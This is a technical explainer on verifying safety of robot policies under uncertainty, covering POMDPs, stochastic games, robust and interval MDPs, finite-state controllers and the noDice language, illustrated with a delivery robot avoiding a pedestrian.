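In an MDP, the safest policy for avoiding a set of bad states needs no memory, because two histories that end in the same state have the same future. In a POMDP, histories that end in the same observation can have different futures. Suppose the robot waits at the depot and takes several readings while the pedestrian, if there is one, stays put, and suppose the sensor's errors are independent. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by four, and each silence divides them by four. After alarm, alarm, silence, the belief is 0.31 and the robot should go long. After a single silence, it is 0.027 and the robot should go short. Both histories end in silence, so a policy that uses only the latest observation must get one of them wrong.

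An agent without memory may have no chance of success. In a grid example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot cannot distinguish two of the cells. If it always goes south in both or always goes east in both, it has no chance of reaching its goal without entering a hazard. It can succeed by going east twice and then south, which requires it to count its moves.

Randomness can sometimes replace memory. Badings and colleagues describe two states that look alike but need opposite actions. An agent without memory that always picks the same action gets stuck in one of them. If it tosses a coin each time instead, it reaches its target with probability 1, because a wrong action here only wastes time. Randomising is a poor substitute for knowing the current state when a wrong action is dangerous. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that randomising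 brings no benefit for avoiding bad states if the policy can use its whole history.

The memory needed can be very large. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) proves this with a family of models built from loops. In the version with five loops, the agent starts on a random loop of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 positions, all of which look the same. At each step the agent names a loop. Naming the loop it is on leads to disaster at that loop's last position and is harmless elsewhere. After each harmless step, the agent returns to the start with probability 0.5. It can also press an exit button, which is safe only at the last position of a loop.

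After *j* steps on the loops, the agent can safely name any loop whose length does not divide *j*. The first *j* that all five lengths divide is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310, when the agent must press the button. An agent that can count to 2,310 stays safe forever with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues show that an agent with fewer than 2,310 memory states has no chance of staying safe forever, even if it randomises, although the model has only 30 states. A run of 2,310 steps without a return to the start is extremely rare, so the result matters only because the specification covers all future time.

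### What can be computed

Hiding the state makes almost every question about the best policy harder, and makes some unanswerable. The table compares MDPs with POMDPs. "P-complete" problems have polynomial-time algorithms. "PSPACE-complete" problems need only polynomial memory, but probably exponential time. "EXPTIME-complete" problems certainly need exponential time in the worst case. No program can answer an "undecidable" problem correctly for every model.

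| Problem | State visible | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy for a limited number of steps | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Can the agent avoid bad states forever with probability 1? | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it reach a goal with probability 1? | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it settle in a good region for good with probability 1? | P-complete | Undecidable |
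| Can it avoid bad states with probability above a given number? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

The result in the first row comes from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987). The paper also shows that spending unlimited time in advance to prepare a fast program for the agent most likely fails, because for some POMDPs the best policy probably can't be implemented with polynomial time and memory. If the agent gets no observations, the problem is NP-complete, which is somewhat easier, since the agent only has to find a good fixed sequence of actions.

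Finding a merely good policy is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best unless widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. Restricting the policy's size helps only a little. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best policy with a short description is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE. Badings and colleagues report that even finding the best randomised policy with no memory is NP-hard. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether policies with little memory can bring the probability of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to 1.

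The undecidability results go back to Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), who asked whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold when plans can be any length. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that this is undecidable even if the agent observes nothing. A plan is then just a string of actions, and the problem resembles an older one about machines that read a string of letters and change state at random. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with a probability above the threshold. One can keep trying longer strings, but there is no general rule for when to stop.

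Undecidability rules out a method that works for every POMDP, but particular ones may still be easy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe tools that use a finite grid of beliefs to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability in question, and refine the grid if the bounds are too far apart. If the upper bound on the risk is below the limit, the engineer has a guarantee and does not need the exact value.

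Limiting the agent to finite memory also makes some undecidable questions decidable. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a finite-memory policy can satisfy an ω-regular objective with probability 1. These objectives are a broad class of specifications about infinite behaviour, such as eventually staying in a good region forever. Since any agent we can build has finite memory, the finite-memory question seems more relevant than the unrestricted one.

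Whether any policy could ever reach a bad state is a safety question that is as easy to answer in a POMDP as in an MDP. It is still enough to search for a path to a bad state because, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out, an agent that picks all its actions at random follows any such path with positive probability, whatever it can see.

### When exact probabilities drop out

Whether an agent can avoid bad states with probability 1 is decidable, and so is whether it can reach a goal with probability 1, because both answers depend only on which states are possible. A belief's support is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. Junges and colleagues use the fact that if an agent starting from one belief can reach its goal with probability 1 and never enter a bad state, it can also do so from any other belief with the same support.

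As in an MDP, the risk of reaching a bad state is exactly zero only if no possible path leads to one. Changing a probability from 0.2 to 0.001 neither creates nor removes a path, so it doesn't affect whether the risk is zero.

Reaching a goal takes a little more argument. Suppose that wherever the agent may be, it has at least some fixed chance η of reaching the goal within the next *n* steps. The probability that it has still not arrived after *k* rounds of *n* steps is at most (1 − η)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero however small η is. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.01 will eventually land heads with probability 1, just like a fair coin. It takes 100 tosses on average instead of two. (An endless run of tails remains possible in principle, but its probability is zero.)

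A finite MDP whose states are supports can therefore replace the infinite belief MDP. With *n* hidden states there are at most 2^*n* − 1 supports, so 30 states can give more than a billion. Junges and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to avoid listing them all, and their method works on POMDPs with billions of supports. Engineers can use the result as a shield for a learning agent.

Supports omit much of the information from the robot's sensor. The pedestrian may be present or absent after either an alarm or silence, so the support is the same in both cases. If the sensor never missed a pedestrian, silence would rule one out and the support would shrink. The risk of 0.068 depends on the exact error rates, but the answer to a question about probability 1 can depend only on which error rates are zero.

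Supports alone are enough to decide whether the agent can be safe with probability 1, but not whether it has any chance of staying safe. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a system that may be in either of two states that look the same. One is safe forever, and the other may lead to disaster. In a model that records only the support, disaster is possible at every step, so the model implies that disaster will eventually happen with probability 1, even though the system may have been in the safe state all along.

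We can treat chance as an opponent when the problem is to avoid bad states with probability 1, but not for the other problems in the table. Chatterjee and colleagues let an adversary pick any next state that has positive probability, and the answer does not change. This replacement fails when the problem is to reach a goal, because an adversary could make the coin land tails forever.

### Finite-state controllers with a guarantee

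Most practical POMDP planners sample many possible futures from the current belief and choose the action that does best on average. They can handle large models but give no guarantee about the risk. Chakraborty and colleagues combine such a planner with a proof step to obtain a finite-state controller, which is a policy with a finite number of memory states, called nodes. The current node and observation determine the next action and the next node.

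A program can compute the risk of a given controller in polynomial time, even though finding the best policy is undecidable. The controller and the POMDP together form a finite Markov chain, whose states are pairs of a POMDP state and a controller node, so the program only has to compute the risk of that chain.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if some policy keeps the risk strictly below λ, so does some finite-state controller. Call a belief secure if the agent can stay safe from there with probability 1. Until the agent reaches a secure belief, disaster remains possible, and a run that never reaches one ends in disaster with probability 1. Safe runs therefore reach a secure belief with probability 1, and nearly all of them do so within some fixed number of steps. The controller only has to remember what happened during those steps and then switch to a policy for secure beliefs,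 which also needs only finite memory.

Their method, CPLUS, has four steps:

1. A learning algorithm asks the sampling planner which action it would take after various histories. The algorithm is a variant of Angluin's L*, which reconstructs a finite automaton from answers to questions.
2. It groups histories after which the planner's answers agree, and makes each group a node of a candidate controller.
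3. The verification program Storm computes the candidate's risk. If it is below the limit, CPLUS returns the controller.
4. Otherwise, Storm returns a finite set of paths to bad states that together exceed the limit. CPLUS looks for a point on these paths where the candidate and the planner disagree, refines the groups, and tries again. If they never disagree, it may report failure.

In one example, a robot crosses a small grid and sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The robot must stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first candidate controller always moves right, and fails this requirement because it leaves the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The second has four memory nodes, which let it count three moves to the right before moving up and down between two safe cells. It stays safe with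 probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729, so the model checker Storm accepts it.

The guarantee comes entirely from Storm's check, so a bad suggestion from the planner can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. If the planner's own policy is good enough and needs only finite memory, CPLUS will eventually find a controller. Otherwise it may run forever, which is expected because the problem is undecidable.

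Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with Storm's own method for POMDPs and with PAYNT, a program that searches through controllers of increasing size. Each had about ten minutes per problem. In a corridor where the robot must move right 50 times and then down, CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, and PAYNT found none. Storm solved the same problem in about a second with a randomised policy. In a game of guessing which of five cards is missing from a deck, CPLUS needed 45 seconds and PAYNT again failed.

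The results were weaker on random grids with holes to avoid. When the robot had to stay safe with a probability above 0.2, CPLUS succeeded on all 20 grids. When the requirement rose to 0.5, CPLUS succeeded on all five of the smallest grids (5 × 5 cells) but on none of the five largest (20 × 20). PAYNT solved 19 of the 20 grids at the 0.5 requirement, almost instantly, because a controller with one node was enough. Storm explored millions of beliefs on these grids and found no policy with any guaranteed chance of staying safe.

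These requirements are far too low for a real robot. A probability of 0.5 allows a disaster in half of all runs, although the corridor tests used 0.99. CPLUS also slows down as the number of possible observations grows, because L* must query each one. The largest model in the main comparison had 66 observations, whereas a camera can produce vastly more distinct images.

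## How can one model hold both chance and an unquantified environment?

The delivery robot chooses its route to keep the risk of a collision low, while a cautious engineer assumes that nature places the pedestrian to make that risk high. An MDP can represent only one of these aims. Stochastic games, MDPs with set-valued transitions and robust MDPs can represent both, and they differ in how much control they give nature. The agent sees the current state in every model below. The robot still has no sensor, so it has to commit to a route before it can find out about the pedestrian.

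### Stochastic games

A stochastic game has random transitions and two or more players. Here we need only two, who have opposite aims and take turns. Each state belongs to either the agent or nature. Its owner picks an action, and the next state is drawn at random from the distribution for that action.

Let *x*(*s*) be the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from state *s*. It is 1 in a bad state. Elsewhere,

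*x*(*s*) = minₐ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *x*(*s*′) if *s* belongs to the agent;

*x*(*s*) = maxₐ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *x*(*s*′) if *s* belongs to nature.

As in an MDP, these equations can have several solutions, and the smallest is the correct one. In the robot's game, the robot controls the first state and each route leads to a state that nature controls, so solving the equations again gives the long route, with its risk of 0.1.

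If we fix the agent's policy, the game becomes an MDP in which only nature chooses. If we fix nature's policy as well, it becomes a Markov chain. A threshold guarantee for the agent's policy therefore bounds the risk of every Markov chain that can result from nature's choice of policy.

The game lets nature put the pedestrian on the short route on every trip. An engineer often knows more than that. For example, a year of records may show that somebody is there on at most a fifth of trips, but a game in which nature's only moves are "present" and "absent" cannot represent this limit.

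### Probabilities on sets of states

Trevizan and colleagues proposed MDPs with set-valued transitions in 2007. In these models, each action leads to one of several sets of states, and each set has a probability. The next state can be any member of the resulting set, but the model assigns no probabilities to the members. If every set contains a single state, the model is an ordinary MDP. If every action leads to one set with probability 1, the model is purely non-deterministic.

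Suppose a barrier closes the short route to pedestrians on 80% of days, at random and without notice to the robot, and nobody has any figures for the other days. The short route then leads with probability 0.8 to the set {absent} and with probability 0.2 to the set {present, absent}. Nature has no choice in the first set and picks "present" in the second, so the worst risk is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1.

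This figure just meets the operator's limit. We get the same figure if we assume only that the probability of a pedestrian, *q*, is at most 0.2.

In general, let *T*(*s*, *a*, Θ) be the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to the set Θ, and let *m*(Θ) be the highest risk *x*(*s*′) of any state *s*′ in Θ. The lowest risk that the agent can guarantee satisfies

*x*(*s*) = minₐ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, Θ) × *m*(Θ),

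where the sum runs over the sets that *a* can lead to. To turn the model into a stochastic game, we make each set a state that belongs to nature, with one move for each member.

The equation takes little computation to solve because it only requires finding the worst member of each set. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound on this computation that grows with the square of the number of states, and in proportion to the number of actions and to the largest number of sets that any action has. More general sets of probabilities require solving an optimisation problem for every state and action in every round of value iteration.

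One example is a robot that builds an arch out of blocks while a person works in the same space. The robot has a "trembling hand", meaning that with a small known probability it moves the wrong block or puts the right one in the wrong place. The person may then move blocks too, and the probability of that is unknown. For each action the robot intends, the error model gives the probability of each action it may carry out instead. Each of these actions leads to the set of arrangements the person can produce in response.

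The person gets a limited number of moves, because the robot could never guarantee an arch if the person could interfere without limit. With five blocks and three human moves, the model had 1,724 states and the program took 46 seconds to compute the best policy. With eight human moves, it had 3,879 states and the program took 347 seconds.

### A robot on a hexagonal grid

In *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu and colleagues apply set-valued transitions to a robot that patrols a map of hexagonal cells. The robot knows its cell and heading, but not its position within the cell. When it faces east in one particular cell and drives forward, the move succeeds with probability 0.8 and takes it into one of two neighbouring cells. Which one it enters depends on its exact position, for which the model has no distribution. The robot drifts into each of two other cells with probability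 0.1.

Suppose the robot could finish its task with probability 0.9 from one of the two intended cells and 0.7 from the other, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 from the cells it may drift into. Nature is modelled as an adversary, so it picks the intended cell from which the robot is less likely to finish. The robot's probability of finishing the task after this move is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67.

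The robot in the experiment has to keep returning to three groups of base stations forever and never enter an obstacle. For an ordinary MDP, the standard method is to combine the model with an automaton that tracks the task, then find the end components. An end component is a group of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Once inside, the agent can visit every state in the group infinitely often with probability 1, so the program only has to maximise the probability of reaching an end component that contains the states the task requires.

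The method fails when transitions lead to sets. For example, a robot may be in a cell next to a base station, where its only action leads to the set {base station, same cell}. The environment can return the robot to the same cell every time, so the robot may never arrive, even though the graph has an arrow from the cell to the station and the two look like an end component. In an MDP, that arrow would have positive probability, so repeated attempts would eventually succeed.

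Yu and colleagues replace end components with a winning region, the set of states from which the robot can visit accepting states infinitely often with probability 1, whatever nature does. Accepting states are those that a run has to keep revisiting to fulfil the task. For each accepting state, the algorithm computes the probability of reaching an accepting state again that the robot can guarantee after leaving. If this is below 1, the algorithm deletes the state and repeats the calculation, since the robot may have relied on that state when returning from others. Once no more states need deleting, those that remain form the winning region, and the robot then has to reach it.

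On a grid of 10 by 5 cells, the combined model had 800 states, 509 of them in the winning region. The robot could guarantee a success probability of 0.85. It succeeded in 868 of 1,000 simulated runs of 2,000 steps each. The simulations resolved nature's choices at random, which usually makes success easier than the worst choices would. The test therefore shows that the policy works, but it could easily miss an error in the worst-case reasoning.

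The timings in the paper compare two kinds of automaton. The limit-deterministic one, which can make a nondeterministic choice at a single point in a run, needed four states for this task, while the conventional deterministic one needed eight. On the 10 by 5 grid, the program computed the policy in 11 seconds with the smaller automaton and 17 with the larger. On a 20 by 10 grid, it took 289 and 748 seconds. These timings don't measure how much computation set-valued transitions save over a general stochastic game, so the argument for that saving depends on the simpler equation.

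### A robot with a battery

Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026) add a limited resource to the model in *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty*. In their example, a vehicle carries goods between warehouses, each move uses some charge, and a few warehouses have chargers. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls short. A human operator may also redirect the vehicle, and the model assigns no probability to this. When the vehicle drives from warehouse 2 towards warehouse 7, its possible destinations are {7, 5} with probability 0.8 and {6, 5} with probability 0.2, where 5 is the place the operator may send it.

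The specification has an absolute part and a probabilistic part. The vehicle must never use more charge than it has, whatever nature picks. Within that limit, it should deliver the goods with the highest probability it can guarantee. A vehicle that stops permanently in the wrong place with some charge left satisfies the first part but fails the second.

To enforce the battery limit, Yin and colleagues add the charge to the state and remove every move that the charge cannot cover. If the vehicle starts the move above with 5 units and uses 2, it arrives at warehouse 5 or 6 with 3 units, or at warehouse 7 with a full battery, because 7 has a charger. This makes the model larger. In the smallest test, with four warehouses, adding the charge increased the number of states from 26 to 286, and adding the automaton for the task increased it to 858.

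Deleting the states and actions that are impossible within the battery limit, before adding the charge, reduced the number of states from 858 to 275. With 16 warehouses, it reduced the number of states from 15,906 to 6,618 and the running time from 247 to 193 seconds. The guaranteed probability of delivery was 0.811 with or without the deletion.

### Robust and interval MDPs

In a robust MDP, nature picks a probability distribution. Each transition distribution is known only to lie in an uncertainty set, nature chooses one from the set, and chance then draws the next state from it. If *U*(*s*, *a*) is the uncertainty set for action *a* in state *s*, the robust Bellman equation for the risk is

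*x*(*s*) = minₐ maxₚ Σₛ′ *p*(*s*′) × *x*(*s*′),

where *p* ranges over *U*(*s*, *a*). Suilen and colleagues state it for rewards, with the minimum and the maximum exchanged. They also describe the translation into a stochastic game. For each state *s* and action *a*, the game has an extra state that belongs to nature, in which each move is one distribution from *U*(*s*, *a*).

The most common version is the interval MDP, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. Suppose an action has two outcomes, the first with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the second with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the first outcome is the good one, nature's worst-case choice is to give it the lowest feasible probability. This is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 rather than the lower bound of 0.5, because the second outcome's probability can't exceed 0.4.

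A simple procedure finds nature's best choice for any number of outcomes:

1. Give every outcome its lower bound. In the example this uses 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute.
2. Sort the outcomes from worst to best for the agent.
3. Raise the worst outcome to its upper bound, then the next worst, until nothing is left. Here the second outcome rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the first, which ends at 0.6.

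Robust value iteration runs this procedure for every state and action in each round. Sorting the outcomes from best to worst instead gives the optimistic value, which assumes the most favorable probabilities the model allows. Together, the two values bound the risk from above and below.

For the delivery robot, suppose *q* may be anything from 0.05 to 0.3. The short route's collision probability, 0.05 + 0.25*q*, then lies between 0.0625 and 0.125. The worst case, 0.125, exceeds the long route's 0.1, so the robot takes the long route. The table compares this with other assumptions about the pedestrian.

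| What the engineer assumes | Worst risk of the short route | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| *q* is exactly 0.1 | 0.075 | Short |
| *q* is at most 0.2 | 0.1 | Either |
| *q* is between 0.05 and 0.3 | 0.125 | Long |
| Nothing | 0.3 | Long |

Set-valued transitions can also express the interval from 0.05 to 0.3. We give probability 0.05 to {present}, 0.7 to {absent} and 0.25 to {present, absent}, and the worst risk is again 0.125. With three or more outcomes, some uncertainty sets cannot be expressed this way.

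Another kind of robust MDP limits the total error in each distribution. An *L*₁-MDP has an estimate of each distribution and allows any other whose absolute differences from it sum to at most *d* over all outcomes. In the worst case, a probability of *d*/2 moves from the best outcomes to the worst. If the estimate is *q* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.1, the probability of a pedestrian can rise to 0.15. The short route's worst-case risk is then 0.0875, which is acceptable.

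Uncertainty sets often come from estimates based on limited data, but they have other uses. For example, an engineer can shrink a huge model by merging similar states and using intervals to cover the differences between them.

Standard methods assume that every distribution in the set allows the same transitions, so each interval must either start above zero or be exactly zero. If one distribution ruled out a transition that another allowed, there would be no single graph in which to search for states of zero risk.

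### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation finds nature's worst choice separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty set lets nature combine these choices freely, a property called (*s*, *a*)-rectangularity. In an *s*-rectangular uncertainty set, choices in different states are independent, but choices for different actions in the same state may constrain each other.

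Real dependencies often break both conditions. Suppose the robot has to cross two streets, each with a pedestrian probability between 0.05 and 0.3. The same group of workers uses both streets, so the two probabilities always add up to 0.35. A model that ignores this link lets nature set both to 0.3. The risk of each crossing is then 0.125, and the risk of a collision somewhere on the trip is 1 − 0.875² = 0.234. With the link, the worst case is 0.3 on one street and 0.05 on the other, which gives 1 − 0.875 × 0.9375 = 0.180. An operator who used the simpler model with a limit of 0.2 for the whole trip would reject a robot that meets the limit.

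Ignoring a dependency errs on the safe side because it gives nature more options, so a threshold guarantee for the rectangular model also holds for the original one. Keeping the dependency makes the calculation much harder. Suilen and colleagues collect results by Wiesemann and colleagues showing that the problem is NP-hard for discounted rewards when nature chooses once and for all, which means it almost certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm.

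| Uncertainty set | Nature's choices are independent across | Policy the agent needs | Computing a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | States and actions | Memoryless, deterministic | Polynomial time |
| Convex | States only | Memoryless, randomised | Polynomial time |
| Convex | Neither | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
| Not convex | States and actions | Memoryless, deterministic | NP-hard |
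| Not convex | States only | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
| Not convex | Neither | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Intervals and *L*₁ bounds give convex sets, and both are (*s*, *a*)-rectangular, so they fall in the easiest row. Even for these sets, the natural counterpart of the linear program for MDPs is not a convex problem, so software uses robust versions of value iteration and policy iteration.

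*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that *s*-rectangularity is necessary for robust Bellman equations to exist. A Bellman equation treats each state separately, but if nature's choices are linked across states, the worst choices for two states may be incompatible.

In the second row of the table, the agent needs a randomised policy, which it never needs for such a goal in an ordinary MDP. An example from Suilen and colleagues shows why. The agent has two actions, and nature picks one number *x* between 0.1 and 0.9 that affects the rewards of both. The first action has an expected reward of 100 − 50*x* and the second 50 + 50*x*. If nature sees the action before it picks *x*, it picks 0.9 against the first and 0.1 against the second, and the agent gets 55 on average either way. If nature picks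 *x* without seeing the action, the agent can choose between the two with a fair coin and get 75 on average, whatever *x* is.

The usual theory of *s*-rectangular sets assumes that nature doesn't see the agent's latest action, and Suilen and colleagues observe that authors often leave this unstated. In the example, the assumption adds 20 units of reward. In a safety case, it could make an unacceptable risk look acceptable, so an engineer should check that the real environment cannot react to the agent's choice before that choice takes effect.

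### Does nature choose once or at every visit?

Models differ in whether nature must use the same distribution each time an agent returns to a state and repeats an action. Under static uncertainty, nature chooses the distribution once, as when a machine has a fixed but unknown failure rate. Under dynamic uncertainty, it chooses again at every visit, as when the failure rate changes with the weather.

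The choice between static and dynamic uncertainty can change the worst-case probability of success from 1 to 0. Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors, exactly one of which is jammed, and may try as often as it likes. Under static uncertainty, the same door stays jammed, so the robot is certain to get out by trying one door and then the other. Under dynamic uncertainty, the jammed door can change with each attempt, so in the worst case the robot always tries the jammed door and never gets out.

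Iyengar proved, as Suilen and colleagues report, that the best policies for the static and dynamic versions have the same worst-case value if the uncertainty set is (*s*, *a*)-rectangular and both the agent and nature use memoryless policies. The reason resembles the argument that the best policy for an MDP needs no memory. The future looks the same at every visit to a state, so the distribution that is worst at one visit is worst at all of them, and nature gains nothing by changing its choice. The two doors violate the first condition because jamming one frees the other. If nature could jam each door independently, it would jam both from the start, and the robot would be stuck in both versions.

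Iyengar's result concerns rewards, but Suilen and colleagues mention a similar one for the probability of reaching a set of states in a Markov chain with intervals. An engineer who has a fixed memoryless deterministic policy and an interval MDP therefore doesn't need to know which reading is right. Where the two differ, a guarantee against dynamic nature is the safer one to have, since nature may always choose to repeat itself. (If the state is hidden, rectangularity is not always enough to make them agree.)

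A multi-environment MDP has a short list of possible environments, one of which is the true one. The two doors are an example, with one environment for each door that could be the jammed one. These models are static and generally not rectangular, so the agent may need to remember what it has tried. Deciding whether the agent can reach a goal with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier than the same problem for POMDPs in general.

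The agreement between static and dynamic uncertainty holds for the worst case but not, in general, for the average. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process earns one unit per step and continues after each step with probability *X*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Under static uncertainty, *X* is drawn once, and the average total is 2.56 because a few processes with a high *X* run for a very long time. Under dynamic uncertainty, a new *X* is drawn at every step, and the average total is only 1.82. The worst case is *X* = 0, which gives a total of 1 under both.

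This example treats the unknown probability as random, with its own distribution. An engineer with such a distribution may want something between the average and the worst case, such as a policy that performs well for 95% of the plausible values. Benyamine and colleagues prove that Bellman equations cannot be used to optimise for this. Among criteria that depend only on the probability distribution of the result and satisfy some technical conditions, they show that dynamic programming works for only three: the worst case, the best case and the average. The 95% criterion is NP-hard to optimise if nature chooses once. The worst case may be too cautious for many purposes, but it is one of the few criteria that an engineer can check state by state.

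### Why sets of distributions are convex

Convexity also solves a problem that arises when we define chance and choice together. Suppose a stranger may place a die with either the one or the six up. The possible distributions are "certainly a one" and "certainly a six". Now suppose we first toss a fair coin, and the stranger has the same choice whichever way it lands. The stranger can now choose the one after heads and the six after tails, which gives a six probability 1/2. This mixture was not among the original possibilities.

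Two reasonable rules conflict here. One is that a coin toss makes no difference if both results lead to the same situation. The other is that a chooser may decide separately after each result. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020), in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, write such rules as equations. Let *y* ⊕ *z* mean that somebody chooses between *y* and *z*, and let *y* +ₚ *z* mean that chance picks *y* with probability *p* and *z* otherwise. The two rules are

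*x* +ₚ *x* = *x*;

*x* +ₚ (*y* ⊕ *z*) = (*x* +ₚ *y*) ⊕ (*x* +ₚ *z*).

Putting *y* ⊕ *z* in place of *x* in the first rule and expanding with the second gives

*y* ⊕ *z* = (*y* ⊕ *z*) +ₚ (*y* ⊕ *z*) = *y* ⊕ *z* ⊕ (*y* +ₚ *z*) ⊕ (*z* +ₚ *y*).

So a choice between *y* and *z* must already include their mixture for every *p*. If we use convex sets from the start, the stranger may produce a six with any probability from 0 to 1, and the coin toss adds no new possibilities.

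Varacca and Winskel proved in 2006 that there is no distributive law between the standard constructions for chance and choice, so the two cannot be combined in the usual way. The construction for choice forms sets of possibilities, and the one for chance forms probability distributions with finitely many outcomes. A distributive law would be a uniform rule that converts a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. It would have to leave trivial cases alone, such as a set with one member, and give the same answer whether one merges nested steps before or after the conversion.

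Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) explain in *noDice* that if a programming language combines chance and choice naively, the meaning of a program can depend on how its steps are grouped. Running *c*₁ and then (*c*₂; *c*₃) may differ from running (*c*₁; *c*₂) and then *c*₃. An engineer who verified a system part by part could then get a different answer from one who verified the whole. Using convex sets removes this dependence on grouping.

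They do so without weakening a guarantee for a single step, because the risk of a mixture is an average of the risks of its components and so never exceeds the highest of them.

### Chance and choice in a programming language

noDice is a language for programs that describe probability distributions. It has a command for tossing a coin with a given probability and another for a choice with no probability attached. The second command stands for the convex set of all distributions over "true" and "false", so it covers a chooser who always answers "true" as well as one who tosses a coin of any bias.

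The order of the two commands matters. Suppose a program tosses a coin that shows "true" with probability 2/3 and checks whether the chooser's answer matches it. If the choice comes first, the probability of a match is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the coin comes first, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because the chooser may copy the coin or contradict it. In Gürtler and Kaminski's semantics, a choice can depend on past chance events but not on future ones. The same convention applies to nature in the models above, so an engineer who writes the steps in the wrong order will give nature too much or too little information.

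Their main example is a vehicle that crosses a runway while a plane approaches. At each step the vehicle moves on with probability 0.5 or 0.75, and the choice between the two is nondeterministic. An imperfect sensor reports the vehicle before the runway, then on it, then past it. Given these reports, noDice computes that the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is at most about 3.6%. Replacing the nondeterministic choice with a fair coin would give a single probability rather than an upper bound, and Gürtler and Kaminski warn that this probability could be arbitrarily far below the worst case.

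Conditioning on reports makes it hard again to verify a program in parts. In an ordinary game, the worst choice at a state is the worst whatever happens elsewhere. With conditioning, nature's choices can also change how likely the evidence is in a branch, and so how much weight that branch gets. In one of the paper's small programs, nature chooses between two continuations of a branch, one that gives the answer "true" with probability 0.5 and one that gives it with probability 0.05. Choosing the second raises the probability of "true" for the whole program from 0.667 to 0.717, because the evidence then rarely fits this branch, and most of the weight goes to the other branch, where "true" has probability 0.75.

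noDice therefore translates the entire program into one MDP and solves that. The translation works only for programs without loops and with a limited range of values.

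## What changes when neither the agent nor nature sees everything?

Stochastic games and robust MDPs usually assume that both the agent and nature see the current state. This is often unrealistic. A robot may not know whether a pedestrian is there, and the pedestrian doesn't know what the robot's sensor has just reported. Hiding the state from the agent can only raise the lowest risk it can guarantee, while hiding it from nature can only lower that risk, because nature then has fewer ways to do harm.

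### Betting on a hidden coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of nature's sight and nature guesses the result. Giro and D'Argenio's *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* uses a game like this to show how the standard analysis of MDPs can mislead. In that analysis, a policy may depend on the whole history, which includes the toss. Nature can therefore always guess right or always guess wrong, like the chooser in the noDice program, and the probability of a correct guess can be anything from 0 to 1.

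If nature can't see the coin, it has to bet on heads with the same probability *g* whichever way the coin landed. The probability of a match is then

0.5*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*) = 0.5,

whatever *g* is. The toss comes before the bet in both versions, so the order of events doesn't settle what nature knows. The model has to specify that separately.

Over-informed schedulers are a particular problem for randomised protocols, because many of these rely on keeping a random choice secret. In the "dining cryptographers" protocol, three cryptographers want to know whether one of them has paid for dinner, but not which one. Each pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, but one who has paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid, without revealing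 who.

The order of the announcements is non-deterministic. A scheduler with access to who paid could always let that person speak first and so reveal the secret. A verifier who considers every scheduler would therefore report that the protocol leaks, even if nothing in the real network has access to that information. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (2007) argues that a scheduler with this much information is too strong an adversary even for obviously correct protocols. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011), which uses the dining cryptographers as an application, notes that researchers outside security have also found such schedulers unrealistic.

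### Schedulers with limited information

Giro and D'Argenio model a system as a set of components, each of which controls some variables and can read some others. A local scheduler makes one component's choices using only the variables that component can read. A distributed scheduler consists of one local scheduler for each component. In the coin game, the component that bets can't read the coin, so the probability of a match is 0.5 under every distributed scheduler.

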